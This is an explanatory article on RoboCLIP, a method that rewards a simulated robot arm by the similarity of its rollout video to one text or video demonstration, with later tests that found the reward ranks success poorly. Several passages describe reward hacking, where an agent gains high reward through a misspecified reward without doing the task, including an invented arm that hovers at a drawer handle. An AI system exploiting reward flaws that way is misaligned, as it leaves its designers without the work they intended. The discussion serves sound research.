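# RoboCLIP: using a video-language model as a reward function from a single demonstration

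## Rewards, demonstrations and video-language models before 2023

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training a simulated robot to do a task from a single example, without a hand-written rule for scoring its attempts. The method scores them with a video-language model, a neural network already trained on web videos and the text that accompanies them. The network turns a recording of each attempt into a list of numbers and does the same with the example, which can be a video or a short text. The closer the two lists are, the higher the robot's reward. The method combines research on how to reward learning robots with research on matching video and language, two fields that had developed largely separately.

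### Rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Take a robot arm that has to close a drawer. At each moment the arm and the drawer are in some state (joint angles, the drawer's position), and a policy, usually a neural network, maps that state to an action such as a small movement of the hand. One complete attempt, from the starting position until time runs out, is a rollout. A reward function gives the agent a number for its behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. More exactly, it maximises the expected value of

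$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 if it is shut at the end and 0 if it is not. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes only at the end of an attempt or on success. This sparse reward is easy to specify correctly but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random, almost never shuts the drawer, and so gets zero on nearly every attempt. A dense reward comes at every step. It could be minus the number of centimetres by which the drawer is still open, so that a push in the right direction raises the reward immediately. The trade-off remained after RoboCLIP. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (2024) attributes the prohibitive running time of learning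 on real robots to sparse rewards, and describes designing dense ones as laborious work that takes expertise in the task.

Part of the labour is measuring the quantities that the reward depends on. Sontakke and colleagues give the example of lifting an object, where the natural reward is proportional to the object's height above the ground. That height is not easy to obtain without full knowledge of the scene. Similarly, finding a drawer's position from camera images takes a tracking system, which somebody must build and which may fail when the robot's arm blocks the view.

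A simulator avoids this problem because it stores the drawer's position. Simulated test suites can therefore include task rewards, which researchers can use to check any substitute. RoboCLIP's experiments use two such suites. Meta-World, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, is a collection of short tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button or opening a faucet. Franka Kitchen, from Gupta and colleagues in 2019, puts an arm in a kitchen with a kettle, a hinged cabinet and a sliding one. The task reward that Sontakke and colleagues measure there rises as the object nears its goal position but does not depend on where the robot's hand is, so moving the hand closer to the kettle without touching it does not increase the reward.

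A reward can also be easy to compute and still be wrong. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the designer of the drawer task wants to help the arm through its slow start and rewards it at every step for keeping its hand near the handle, expecting that it will soon push. The arm may learn to keep its hand there for the whole rollout and leave the drawer open. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward function scores highly and what its designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains high reward through such a mismatch without doing the task. A mismatch can remain in a reward function without harm as long as no agent finds it, but training is a search for high scores, so longer training gives an agent more chances to find it.

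### Demonstrations

A robot can also be trained from demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to copy the expert's action in each demonstrated state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that this tends to need a great deal of data because errors compound. A small error takes the robot into a state slightly unlike any the expert visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. It evaluates whole trajectories, so compounding error is not an issue, but many such algorithms must repeatedly run a full course of reinforcement learning while they search for the reward.

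Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, removes that inner loop with the help of a discriminator. This is a classifier $D$ that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. In each round the agent carries out some rollouts, and an update to the discriminator pushes its output up on the agent's state-action pairs and down on the expert's. The policy then takes a step of reinforcement learning with $\log D$ as a cost, that is, a negative reward, which moves it towards behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Both updates act on one expression:

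$$\underset{\text{agent}}{\text{average}}\,\big(\log D\big) \;+\; \underset{\text{expert}}{\text{average}}\,\big(\log(1-D)\big) \;-\; \lambda H.$$

The averages run over the agent's pairs and the expert's pairs, and $H$, weighted by $\lambda$, measures the policy's randomness. The discriminator's updates raise the expression and the policy's updates lower it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an ideal end point where the discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere because the agent's pairs are indistinguishable from the expert's.

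AIRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, also learns its reward by training a policy against a discriminator. It is designed to produce a reward function that remains usable after training. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) reports that AIRL recovers rewards that are robust to changes in dynamics, meaning the way the world responds to an action. For example, the dynamics change if a drawer is given stiffer runners.

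Both methods infer expert behaviour from the demonstrations alone, and a single demonstration provides little evidence of it. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of samples omits most of what the expert might do, so exact matching would teach the agent to avoid good states that happen to be missing from the samples. Similarly, a discriminator trained on one recording of a closing drawer can reject anything that departs from that path, including other good ways of closing the drawer.

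The number of demonstrations GAIL needs depends on the task. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it matched or came close to the expert with a single trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs on three classic control problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill). Four trajectories were too few on Reacher, where a small arm moves to a target. The expert averaged about −4 and a random policy −43, while GAIL averaged −67 without the randomness term and −32 with the term at its best setting. With eleven trajectories, GAIL reached −6. The smallest set they tried for a simulated humanoid had 80 trajectories.

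GAIL's discriminator also takes states and actions as input, so the demonstration has to come from the robot, or from something with the same joints in the same surroundings. More data of the same kind does not remove this restriction. A phone video of a person closing a kitchen drawer contains no joint angles or motor commands. Using it requires a way to compare behaviour in images that does not have to be learned from the demonstration itself.

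### Putting video and text in one space

Such comparisons came from research on vision and language. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes from a video, an image or a text so that they can be compared. The best-known model that does this is CLIP, from 2021, which has one encoder for images and another for text. *CLIP-Motion* (2023) explains that CLIP is trained on batches of matched pairs. In a batch of 100 photographs with their captions, each photograph has one right caption and 99 wrong ones. The contrastive loss raises the similarity of each photograph to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the others. After enough batches, images and texts with related content lie close together in the same space.

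CLIP measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. Other models, including the one RoboCLIP uses, take the scalar product, which also depends on their lengths.

RoboCLIP needed a model that takes in a whole clip, and Sontakke and colleagues chose S3D ("separable 3D CNN"). Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, had designed S3D to sort videos into action categories, and it had no text encoder. I3D, an older type of video network, slides small three-dimensional filters over the frames, with two dimensions for the picture and one for time. S3D splits many of these into a filter over the picture followed by a filter over time. This cut the number of parameters from about 12 million to under 9 million and slightly raised accuracy, from 71.1% to 72.2%, on Kinetics, a large set of YouTube clips of human actions.

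A video of someone opening a drawer, played backwards, looks much like a video of someone closing it, so a useful reward model has to detect the direction of time. Xie and colleagues trained I3D on clips in normal order and tested it on reversed ones. On Kinetics, accuracy stayed at 71.1%. On Something-something, a dataset whose categories include pushing an object from left to right and from right to left, it fell from 45.8% to 15.2%. Apparently such a network learns the order of events when its training categories depend on it. The experiment used I3D trained as a classifier, so it does not establish how S3D behaves after training on text.

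The text came from HowTo100M, a dataset of 1.22 million narrated videos. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) collected them by searching YouTube for about 23,600 physical tasks from WikiHow, with "how to" in front of each. They split the videos at the subtitle lines into 136 million clips, which average about four seconds and are each paired with the words spoken at that moment. The videos show people cooking, gardening or doing handicrafts. Sontakke and colleagues note that the dataset contains no robotic manipulation.

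The speech in a video is a poor caption because people describe a step before they do it, or ask viewers to subscribe. Miech and colleagues checked 400 random clips paired with speech by hand, and at least one thing mentioned was visible in 51% of them. A model trained on such pairs also has to reject wrong captions, and if these all come from other videos, it may only need to recognise the kitchen. For their 2019 model, they therefore took half of the mismatches from the same video, which raised the share of searches for cooking clips that ranked the right clip in the top ten from 18.1% to 24.8%.

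RoboCLIP uses a different model from that 2019 one, which worked on features that other networks had already extracted. Its S3D with a text encoder almost certainly comes from Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), whose *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* describes training it from scratch on HowTo100M with a loss named MIL-NCE. Sontakke and colleagues never mention MIL-NCE, but their settings match those recommended for the public release, *S3D HowTo100M*. The recommended settings are clips of 32 frames, images 200 to 256 pixels on a side and scoring by scalar product, and RoboCLIP uses 32 frames, 250 pixels and a scalar product.

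MIL-NCE handles badly timed narration by treating both the words spoken during a clip and the nearest other lines of narration as possible matches. Miech and colleagues settled on five candidates in total. The loss exponentiates the scalar product of the clip's embedding and each candidate's text embedding, then adds up the results. It divides this sum by the same sum plus the corresponding values for mismatched pairs from the rest of the batch. Training increases the logarithm of this fraction. One good match among the five is enough to make the fraction large, so an irrelevant line, such as a remark about subscribing, has little effect.

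The resulting model was good at finding videos that match a text query. On YouCook2, a set of cooking clips outside its training data, the S3D version ranked the right clip in its top ten for 51.2% of queries, compared with 0.3% by chance.

Two traits of Miech and colleagues' video-language model affect its use as a source of rewards. First, its text encoder is close to a bag of words. It transforms each word separately and keeps the largest value in each dimension, so word order makes no difference. Miech and colleagues found that this beat more elaborate language models on average, because matching usually requires only spotting the main keywords. Second, the loss only separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, with no term that makes the score rise as a task nears completion. Clips of a half-closed drawer and a closed one may therefore both be good matches for "closing a drawer".

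### Three precursors

By 2022 several groups had derived rewards from video or from models like CLIP. In 2021 Annie Chen, Suraj Nair and Chelsea Finn, who later co-wrote *RoboCLIP*, learned a visual reward function from videos of people and used it to control a robot. According to Sontakke and colleagues, the 2021 reward model needed paired human and robot data from the robot's environment. Engineers therefore didn't have to write a reward function by hand, but they had to collect new data for each new environment.

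In the basic version of the method in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) reward the agent at each step with the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the current image and of a sentence describing the goal. For "inverted pendulum", the score rose as the pendulum came upright. For "yellow object close to a blue object", it rose as the objects approached each other but dipped in the image where they were closest. The reward was therefore misspecified, since the best state in the series did not get the highest score.

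Mahmoudieh and colleagues blamed CLIP's poor handling of spatial relations and trained a new reward model to work around it. They used CLIP only to locate each object in images from random arm movements, captioned the images by applying hand-set rules to the coordinates ("left of" means a smaller horizontal coordinate), and trained the new model on those captions. In a planar set-up, it did as well at pushing, stacking and placing as a reward with access to the true positions. The method required the names of the objects in advance, the spatial rules, suitable camera angles and images from the robot's environment.

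In MineDojo (2022), Fan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on YouTube videos of people playing the video game Minecraft, with the English transcripts as text. They used the resulting model, MineCLIP, to reward an agent for how well its recent play matched a written instruction. Agents trained this way could carry out a range of tasks with no hand-designed dense reward. The approach required a large stock of narrated video from the environment in which the agent would act. Minecraft players had already posted such videos on YouTube, but no comparable collection existed for a robot arm in Meta-World.

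## The RoboCLIP method and its experiments, 2023

RoboCLIP applies S3D, a model already trained on HowTo100M, to recordings of a simulated arm. It leaves S3D's weights unchanged and needs no narrated videos of robots. Sumedh Sontakke and colleagues presented the method in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Sontakke, Jesse Zhang, Erdem Bıyık and Laurent Itti were at the University of Southern California (USC), Karl Pertsch at Berkeley and Stanford, Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, and Sébastien Arnold at Google Research. Hardesty (2023), in *Once is enough*, an article for USC's engineering school, traces the project to Sontakke's dislike of how much data a robot needed for household tasks such as opening doors and cabinets.

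The method depends on S3D giving an action much the same embedding regardless of who performs it or where. Sontakke and colleagues expected this because the clips in HowTo100M differ in camera angle, actor, lighting and background. If they were right, the embedding of a clip of a robot arm closing a drawer would be close to that of a clip of a person closing one.

### From a rollout to a reward

Training repeats one cycle. The policy controls the arm for a rollout of 128 steps while the program stores a camera image at each step. The program thins the 128 images to 32, the clip length S3D expects, and crops each to its central 250 by 250 pixels. S3D's video encoder turns this clip into a vector $z^v$. The demonstration becomes a vector $z^d$ in the same space. A sentence goes through the text encoder, and a video goes through the same preparation and the same video encoder as the rollout.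 The reward at step $t$ of a rollout that ends at step $T$ is

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0, & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v, & t = T. \end{cases}$$

The agent's reward is zero at every step until the last, when it is the similarity score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy before the next rollout. Sontakke and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves the policy in small steps and learns only from rollouts by the policy's latest version.

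This reward is sparse, but unlike a reward of 1 for a shut drawer and 0 otherwise, it can give failed attempts different scores. If a rollout that nudges the drawer scores slightly higher than one that misses it, PPO can learn from the difference from the start. Itti told Hardesty that the model watches the robot "babbling around" until it starts to get the task right. Itti also said that the model produces a textual description from the video, but the algorithm has no such step, since S3D returns only a vector. The drawback of a single score is that it covers 128 actions, so PPO needs many rollouts to work out which of them raised it.

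The scalar product is unscaled, which has a consequence that follows from its definition:

$$z^d \cdot z^v = |z^d|\,|z^v| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The demonstration is fixed, so its length $|z^d|$ multiplies every score by the same amount. The length $|z^v|$ can change from one rollout to the next. When the cosine is positive, a rollout can therefore earn more because its embedding is longer, without pointing any more closely in the demonstration's direction.

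RoboCLIP's reward depends only on images, while the policy receives the simulator's true state. Sontakke and colleagues chose this arrangement to isolate the effect of a video-based reward. Their main comparison methods, GAIL and AIRL, used the true state for both the reward and the policy, a comparison they call unfair to RoboCLIP. On a real robot, the reward would no longer require anyone to track the drawer's position, but this policy still would, unless it learned to act from images.

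### Tasks described in words

Before training policies on text, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D's scores tracked success in Meta-World. They collected ten videos per task with varying true rewards and scored their similarity to descriptions of a robot closing a green drawer, opening a green drawer, pushing a red button and turning a faucet. They then computed the correlation between true reward and similarity score for each pair of task and description. The correct description gave the highest correlation for every task.

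The result is encouraging, particularly for the two drawer tasks, whose descriptions differ by one word, but the evidence is thin. A correlation over ten videos has to exceed about 0.63 to differ from zero at the conventional 5% level, and the highest of four correlations may still be low. The paper also describes the matrix inconsistently, as correlations in the main text and as similarities between videos and descriptions in the caption. High similarities for the right pairs would show only that S3D can distinguish the tasks, not that its scores rise with progress on any one of them.

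The first policies learned three Meta-World tasks from text descriptions: "robot closing green drawer" for Drawer-Close, "robot pushing red button" for Button-Press and "robot closing black box" for Door-Close. The Door-Close description uses "box" instead of "door", presumably because the simulated object looks like a box. Even a short description may therefore need to be adapted to the simulator's graphics.

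Sontakke and colleagues measure the true task reward that a policy earns after training only on the RoboCLIP reward. They call this zero-shot performance, although the policy has already practised the task over many rollouts. On all three tasks, RoboCLIP's zero-shot reward was more than double that of GAIL and AIRL. RoboCLIP also stayed ahead when the agents went on to train on the true reward.

Sontakke and colleagues write in the paper that these agents completed the tasks even before the additional training. However, they report on their project website that the policy trained on text closed the drawer but, in Door-Close, moved towards the door without closing it. A policy trained using a video of an expert as its demonstration did close the door.

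### Tasks shown on video

A text reward depends on S3D placing the simulated scene near the words that describe it, and Sontakke and colleagues judged that S3D did this poorly for Franka Kitchen. They instead gave RoboCLIP one video of a successful attempt at each task, recorded in the same simulated kitchen. The three tasks involved the kettle, the sliding cabinet and the hinged cabinet. They report that RoboCLIP solved all three, while the GAIL and AIRL agents generally did not interact with the target objects at all.

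It is a little surprising that this works, because S3D's training loss compares clips only with text, so training did not directly shape the product of two video embeddings. Clips that match the same words should still end up near each other indirectly. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode motion even where they capture little of what a scene means.

Two of the kitchen policies support this idea because they copied the demonstration's movements as well as its result. In the sliding-cabinet video, the arm moves in a wide circular arc. The trained policy made the same sweep, missed the cabinet on the first pass, and adjusted to reach the handle. In the hinged-cabinet video, the arm twirls its wrist as it opens the door. The policy learned the twirl too but missed the handle, and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge, where a push has the least leverage.

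The Hinge policy did what its designers wanted, so it is not a case of reward hacking, but it shows how much a single recording specifies besides the task. The video contained both a twirl and an opening door, and the scalar product has no term that identifies opening the door as the goal. A direct test would be to score a rollout that includes the twirl but leaves the cabinet shut. If that score were close to the score for a full success, an agent could earn most of the reward from the twirl alone. Sontakke and colleagues do not report such a test.

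The RoboCLIP experiments also used demonstration videos from outside the simulator, the use that most clearly set the method apart from GAIL. Two were stock animations of a hand, one pushing a red button and the other opening a green drawer. The third was a phone recording of a person opening a fridge in the laboratory's kitchen. The corresponding Meta-World tasks were Button-Press, Drawer-Open and Door-Open. The paper states that GAIL and AIRL learned from the same single demonstration with state information, but an animation contains no joint angles, so they presumably received a robot's trajectory for the same task. The zero-shot performance of GAIL and AIRL was two to three times worse than RoboCLIP's.

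However, none of the three RoboCLIP policies finished its task. The arm came close to the button but missed it, and it took hold of the drawer and the door handle but did not fully open the drawer or the door. RoboCLIP could still score far above GAIL and AIRL because Meta-World's task rewards give partial credit for approaching and moving the object. The human and animated videos evidently directed the arm to the right object, but they did not provide enough guidance for the last part of the movement. On the website, Sontakke and colleagues describe rewards from such videos as "somewhat noisier".

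### Combining demonstrations

Sometimes the only video available shows a related task. Sontakke and colleagues tested whether they could edit its embedding with words. They had a video of a robot pushing a button, wanted a robot that pushes a drawer shut, and computed

$$z^{\text{edited}} = z^{\text{video}}(\text{push button}) - z^{\text{text}}(\text{button}) + z^{\text{text}}(\text{drawer}).$$

The scalar product is linear, so the reward is a sum of three scores. A rollout gains by resembling the button video, loses by matching the word "button" and gains by matching the word "drawer". Ideally, the two word terms would replace the button with the drawer and leave the pushing motion intact. Their weight depends on the lengths of the vectors, which the method does not equalise.

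On Drawer-Close, the edited vector led to higher zero-shot performance than the text description alone. Sontakke and colleagues write that it also beat training on the dense task reward. This second result may reflect a limited amount of training, since an agent trained directly on the measure used to grade it should be hard to beat in the long run. The researchers tried the vector arithmetic only on this task, which suits it because pressing a button and closing a drawer both require a push.

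More demonstrations of the right task, on the other hand, made things worse. In an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, Sontakke and colleagues compared one, two and four videos, and one worked best. Their explanation is that the scalar product blends the videos. If the reward is the average score against $n$ demonstrations, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z^d_k \cdot z^v = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z^d_k\right)\cdot z^v,$$

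so the agent is in effect trying to match one averaged vector. That average need not be the embedding of any successful rollout. Suppose, as an invented example, that one video shows the arm pulling a drawer by its handle and another shows it hooking the drawer's edge. The average may then favour a movement between the two that opens nothing. Collecting more examples is the usual remedy when imitation falls short, and with GAIL it generally helps. RoboCLIP in this form cannot make use of it.

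An additional demonstration did help when it was used for fine-tuning. On harder Meta-World tasks such as Coffee-Push and Faucet-Open, policies trained on text sometimes approached the object without completing the task. Sontakke and colleagues fine-tuned each of these policies on a single robot demonstration by behavioural cloning. They report complete success and a reward improvement of about 200%, or roughly a tripling. They call the result competitive with FISH, a method that Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2023 for imitating from about a minute of demonstrations. In the doctoral dissertation *Foundation Models for Embodied AI*, Sontakke (2024) goes further and lists FISH among the methods that RoboCLIP outperforms.

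The fine-tuned policies are weaker evidence for the method's main attraction because they need an additional demonstration that includes actions as well as states. This demonstration has to come from the robot, so somebody must steer or program the arm to produce it. A user who starts with a sentence or a phone video then needs a second demonstration of the kind that RoboCLIP was meant to make unnecessary. The experiment does suggest that the RoboCLIP reward can bring a policy close enough to success that one such demonstration is enough to finish training it.

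### The choice of network

Two other ablations concern S3D. The first replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised copy. This is a serious control because earlier researchers had found that random networks retain useful information about images and can provide rewards that encourage exploration. A random network also gives identical clips identical embeddings, so it might reward clips that look almost the same as a video from the same simulator. If the random network worked about as well as the trained one, RoboCLIP's success with such videos would owe little to S3D's training on HowTo100M.

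Sontakke and colleagues show the result only as a bar in a plot, without giving a number or discussing it. Their statement that a single video demonstration gave the best signal implies that the trained network performed better. They do not say how much better, which matters for their hypothesis.

The second ablation replaced S3D with CLIP. Sontakke and colleagues gave CLIP the last image of each rollout and rewarded the agent for that image's similarity to a text description. The policies performed very poorly. The researchers concluded that CLIP provided no useful signal and attributed this to a lack of information about motion.

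The absence of motion is a plausible explanation for CLIP's failure, but the experiment does not isolate it. CLIP received a text demonstration, whereas the S3D versions in the same plot received videos, and the two networks had different training data. Motion is also not always necessary for judging success, since a single picture can show that a drawer is shut. Other groups later trained agents successfully on CLIP's scores for single images, so the failure probably reflects this particular set-up as well as the absence of motion.

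### How much better, and at what

The RoboCLIP abstract reports zero-shot performance two to three times that of competing imitation learning methods. Hardesty, writing for the public, calls it "two to three times better." The figure rests mainly on a comparison with GAIL and AIRL, each given one demonstration. Both normally need more, as Sontakke and colleagues point out, but their rewards were based on the true state of every object, while RoboCLIP had only images. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a frozen video-language model can extract more from one example than a discriminator can learn from it. It is weak evidence of how RoboCLIP would compare with methods that have their usual amount of data.

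The ratio is also hard to interpret. Sontakke and colleagues call it a ratio of task success in the introduction, but the plots show reward per episode, and twice the reward need not mean twice as many completed tasks. The rewards in the Franka Kitchen plots are negative, with axes that run from −190 to −165 on one task and from −80 to 0 on the other two, so "two to three times higher" has no clear meaning there. A success rate for each task would have been easier to interpret, particularly since the website describes several policies that stopped just short of finishing.

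Another problem is that Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used the true task reward to pick the best version of the policy to evaluate. The reward that RoboCLIP is supposed to replace therefore influenced every zero-shot result. If a policy learned to close the drawer halfway through training and later drifted towards behaviour with a higher similarity score but a worse outcome, this procedure would select the earlier version, and the drift would not appear in the results. Sontakke and colleagues do not state whether they selected the GAIL and AIRL policies in the same way.

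Sontakke and colleagues list this as a limitation. Outside a simulator, no true reward is available, so a person would have to monitor training and decide when to stop. They also report that training sometimes became unstable when they switched a policy from the RoboCLIP reward to the true one. PPO learns to estimate how much reward to expect, and similarity scores are small, so its estimate may be badly wrong once larger task rewards replace them. They expect this problem to matter more for longer tasks. Finally, they are concerned that biases in the video-language model could affect the robot's behaviour in ways that nobody has yet described.

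All the experiments took place in simulation, where failed attempts used up only computing time. Sontakke later named the need for trial and error as RoboCLIP's biggest limitation. One video can specify the task, but the robot still has to explore to learn it, and in a setting such as surgery a single bad attempt could be disastrous.

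## What later tests found about the RoboCLIP reward, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 results could not isolate how well the similarity score works, because the true task reward also influenced them. At least three groups have since compared their own methods with RoboCLIP. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on RoboCLIP's video version. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the text version to score recorded videos. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a text-based score with the task reward.

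| Test | Demonstration | Encoder | Task reward added on Meta-World? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huey and colleagues | Video | S3D | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | S3D | No policy trained |
| Luo and colleagues | Text | ViCLIP-L, a newer video-language model | Yes |

All three groups had more reason to tune their own method than to tune RoboCLIP. However, the *ReWiND* group is unlikely to have misunderstood RoboCLIP, because three of its members (Sumedh Sontakke, Erdem Bıyık and Jesse Zhang) also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

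### Policies trained on the video version

Huey and colleagues gave RoboCLIP one robot video for each of ten Meta-World tasks. They kept the single reward at the end of each rollout but used cosine similarity instead of the scalar product. Because of a software conflict, they also replaced PPO with SAC (soft actor-critic), which can reuse old rollouts. They scored the final policy by dividing the number of steps it spent in a successful state by the expert's number, so 1 equals the expert and 0 means the policy never succeeded.

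The main experiment used demonstrations with distorted timing. The first fifth of each video stayed at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster, so the opening fifth took up 56% to 71% of the new video. RoboCLIP failed on all ten tasks.

With undistorted videos, RoboCLIP still scored zero on nine of the ten tasks, so the distortion was not the main cause. On the tenth, Door-Close, it averaged 0.47 over three training runs with a standard error of 0.38, so the runs must have differed widely. It averaged 0.05 over all ten tasks, while the other methods in the comparison averaged between 0.21 and 0.57.

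These results conflict with the 2023 ones less than they appear to. In 2023, one arm stopped before the door was fully open and earned partial credit, but it would score zero by Huey and colleagues' measure. Huey and colleagues also evaluated the last version of each policy instead of the best one. The success on Door-Close agrees with the 2023 result for a policy trained on an expert's video.

Huey and colleagues also tested RoboCLIP on four tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to stay upright and move its arms into a set position. The RoboCLIP policies succeeded for an average of 12 of the 120 steps in each rollout. Three of the four simpler comparison methods did worse, and the best method reached about 63. RoboCLIP averaged 34 steps for raising the right arm and 5 for raising the left. This gap between mirror-image tasks suggests that chance or the camera angle affected the result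 as much as the task did.

### Scores from the text version

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward without training a policy, which would have tested the learning algorithm too. For each of 17 Meta-World tasks, they took five successful demonstrations and computed the correlation between a model's score and the time elapsed. A good measure of progress would give a correlation near 1, because the robot gets closer to finishing as a successful demonstration goes on.

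RoboCLIP's correlation was 0.01. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model that the researchers prompted to estimate progress, reached 0.52. The researchers' own model reached 0.83 after training on demonstrations of 20 other Meta-World tasks, among other data. LIV, a reward model trained on kitchen videos, scored −0.03 as released and 0.55 after fine-tuning on the demonstrations of those 20 tasks, which suggests that such training matters a lot.

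RoboCLIP scores each rollout once, as a whole, so a low correlation with time is not by itself a serious failure. Zhang and colleagues presumably had to score each video up to successive points, and Sontakke and colleagues had not designed RoboCLIP for that use.

A second test avoids this objection by comparing whole rollouts. For each task, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch and collected two videos each of failures, near-successes and successes. They then ranked the three groups by average score and measured the rank correlation with the correct order. RoboCLIP's correlation was 0.00, which is the average for random orders. The correct order would give 1 and the reverse order −1.

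This is the most damaging measurement of the text version, since PPO can learn a task from one score per rollout only if better rollouts tend to score higher. But with two videos per group, the ranking for any single task is unreliable, and RoboCLIP could have averaged zero by ranking videos correctly for some tasks and incorrectly for others.

Zhang and colleagues reworded each task's instruction in three ways, such as "shut the door" for "close the door", but the rank correlation between RoboCLIP's reward and time stayed at about zero for all of them. On videos of a real pair of low-cost robot arms, the correlation was 0.04.

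### Adding the score to the task reward

RoboCLIP did better when Luo and colleagues added its video-text score to the task reward. They trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks with TQC, another reinforcement learning algorithm. RoboCLIP came second of five methods, with an average rank of 2.00. Their own method averaged 1.50, and TQC with the task reward alone averaged 2.20.

The published success rates average 51% for RoboCLIP and 44% for TQC alone over the ten tasks. The added score raised the success rate on four tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on three that every TQC-based agent solved. The largest gains were on Push-Wall (from 10% to 60%) and Peg-Unplug-Side (from 30% to 80%), and the largest loss was on Push-Back (from 60% to 20%). RoboCLIP never succeeded on Hammer or Stick-Pull.

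These differences are uncertain because each task had only five training runs. The 80% on Peg-Unplug-Side has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. On nine tasks for a simulated humanoid, RoboCLIP again had the second-best average rank, 2.89, but was not the best on any task. It scored higher than TQC alone on four tasks and lower on five.

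The task reward could guide these agents even where the similarity score was uninformative. Luo and colleagues suggest that one score per rollout helps exploration on short tasks with a single object. If so, the score may help by making agents try more varied behaviour, even if it doesn't rank that behaviour well. Adding a score from an untrained network instead would help separate the effect of more varied behaviour from the effect of good ranking.

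### Telling tasks apart and telling success from failure

The zero correlations seem to contradict the 2023 alignment matrix, where the correct description scored highest for every task. The simplest explanation is that recognising a task is easier than judging how well a robot does it. A green drawer is in view whether or not the arm closes it, and S3D's training on captions mostly taught it to recognise such things.

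As an invented example, suppose the words "green drawer" add 10 points to the score of any video showing one, a finished closing movement adds 1, and irrelevant details of the arm's path add or subtract up to 3. The drawer description would then always score higher than a button description on these videos, but a failed attempt to close the drawer could easily outscore a successful one.

This explanation fits best if the 2023 matrix contains similarities. If it contains correlations with the true reward, S3D did follow success to some extent on those four tasks. The different results may then come from the tasks and descriptions used. Of the three tasks that Sontakke and colleagues trained from text, only Door-Close is among the 17 that Zhang and colleagues scored, and it is the one the text-trained policy did not finish. The 2023 descriptions, such as "robot closing black box", also suited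 the simulator's graphics, whereas "close the door" does not. Running the ranking test on the original tasks with the original descriptions would resolve much of the uncertainty.

Even a reward that mainly detects the right object and a roughly suitable movement could have been enough to train many of the 2023 policies to the performance they reached.

### Length and direction

The effect of length on RoboCLIP's scalar product can reverse a ranking. Suppose a demonstration has the embedding $(3, 4)$, with two numbers instead of hundreds. A good rollout with the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ points in the same direction but has length 1, so its scalar product with the demonstration is 5. A bad rollout with the embedding $(10, 0)$ points in a different direction but scores 30 because it is longer.

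| Rollout | Scalar product with $(3,4)$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Good, $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$ | $5/(5 \times 1) = 1$ |
| Bad, $(10, 0)$ | $30 + 0 = 30$ | $30/(5 \times 10) = 0.6$ |

The good rollout has the higher cosine similarity, but the scalar product gives the bad one six times the reward. An agent trained on the scalar product would learn the bad behaviour, and more training would only make that behaviour more consistent.

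S3D's training does not rule this out. Lengthening a clip's vector multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them and lowers the MIL-NCE loss whenever the right caption already scores highest. Length may partly reflect how easily S3D can match a clip to some text, which differs from how well the clip matches the demonstration.

Huey and colleagues used cosine similarity, which removes the effect of the embeddings' length, but RoboCLIP still failed on nine of ten tasks. At least part of the problem must therefore come from embeddings that point in the wrong direction or a signal too weak to learn from.

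### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

The cosine itself also has faults, which *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied in rewards from CLIP and from X-CLIP, a related model for video. The paper did not test RoboCLIP, and its agents played games instead of controlling robot arms, but its rewards also came from matching behaviour to text. The games were *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in the right order. In each game, the agent followed a list of written instructions and earned extra reward when its behaviour matched the current instruction.

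Huang and colleagues focused on false positive rewards, which an agent receives for behaviour that does not accomplish the task. They trace these to two weaknesses. The first, state entanglement, is confusing inputs that look or sound alike but lead to different outcomes, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". They tested for it by playing recordings backwards and negating instructions. The second, composition insensitivity, is rewarding behaviour that is incomplete or in the wrong order. An agent may earn a high score for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" after only picking up the tool, or for doing maintenance before turning off the machinery. They tested for this by joining two recordings and their instructions, then swapping the order of only the recordings or only the instructions, or cutting out a part. The altered pairs no longer matched but still received high scores.

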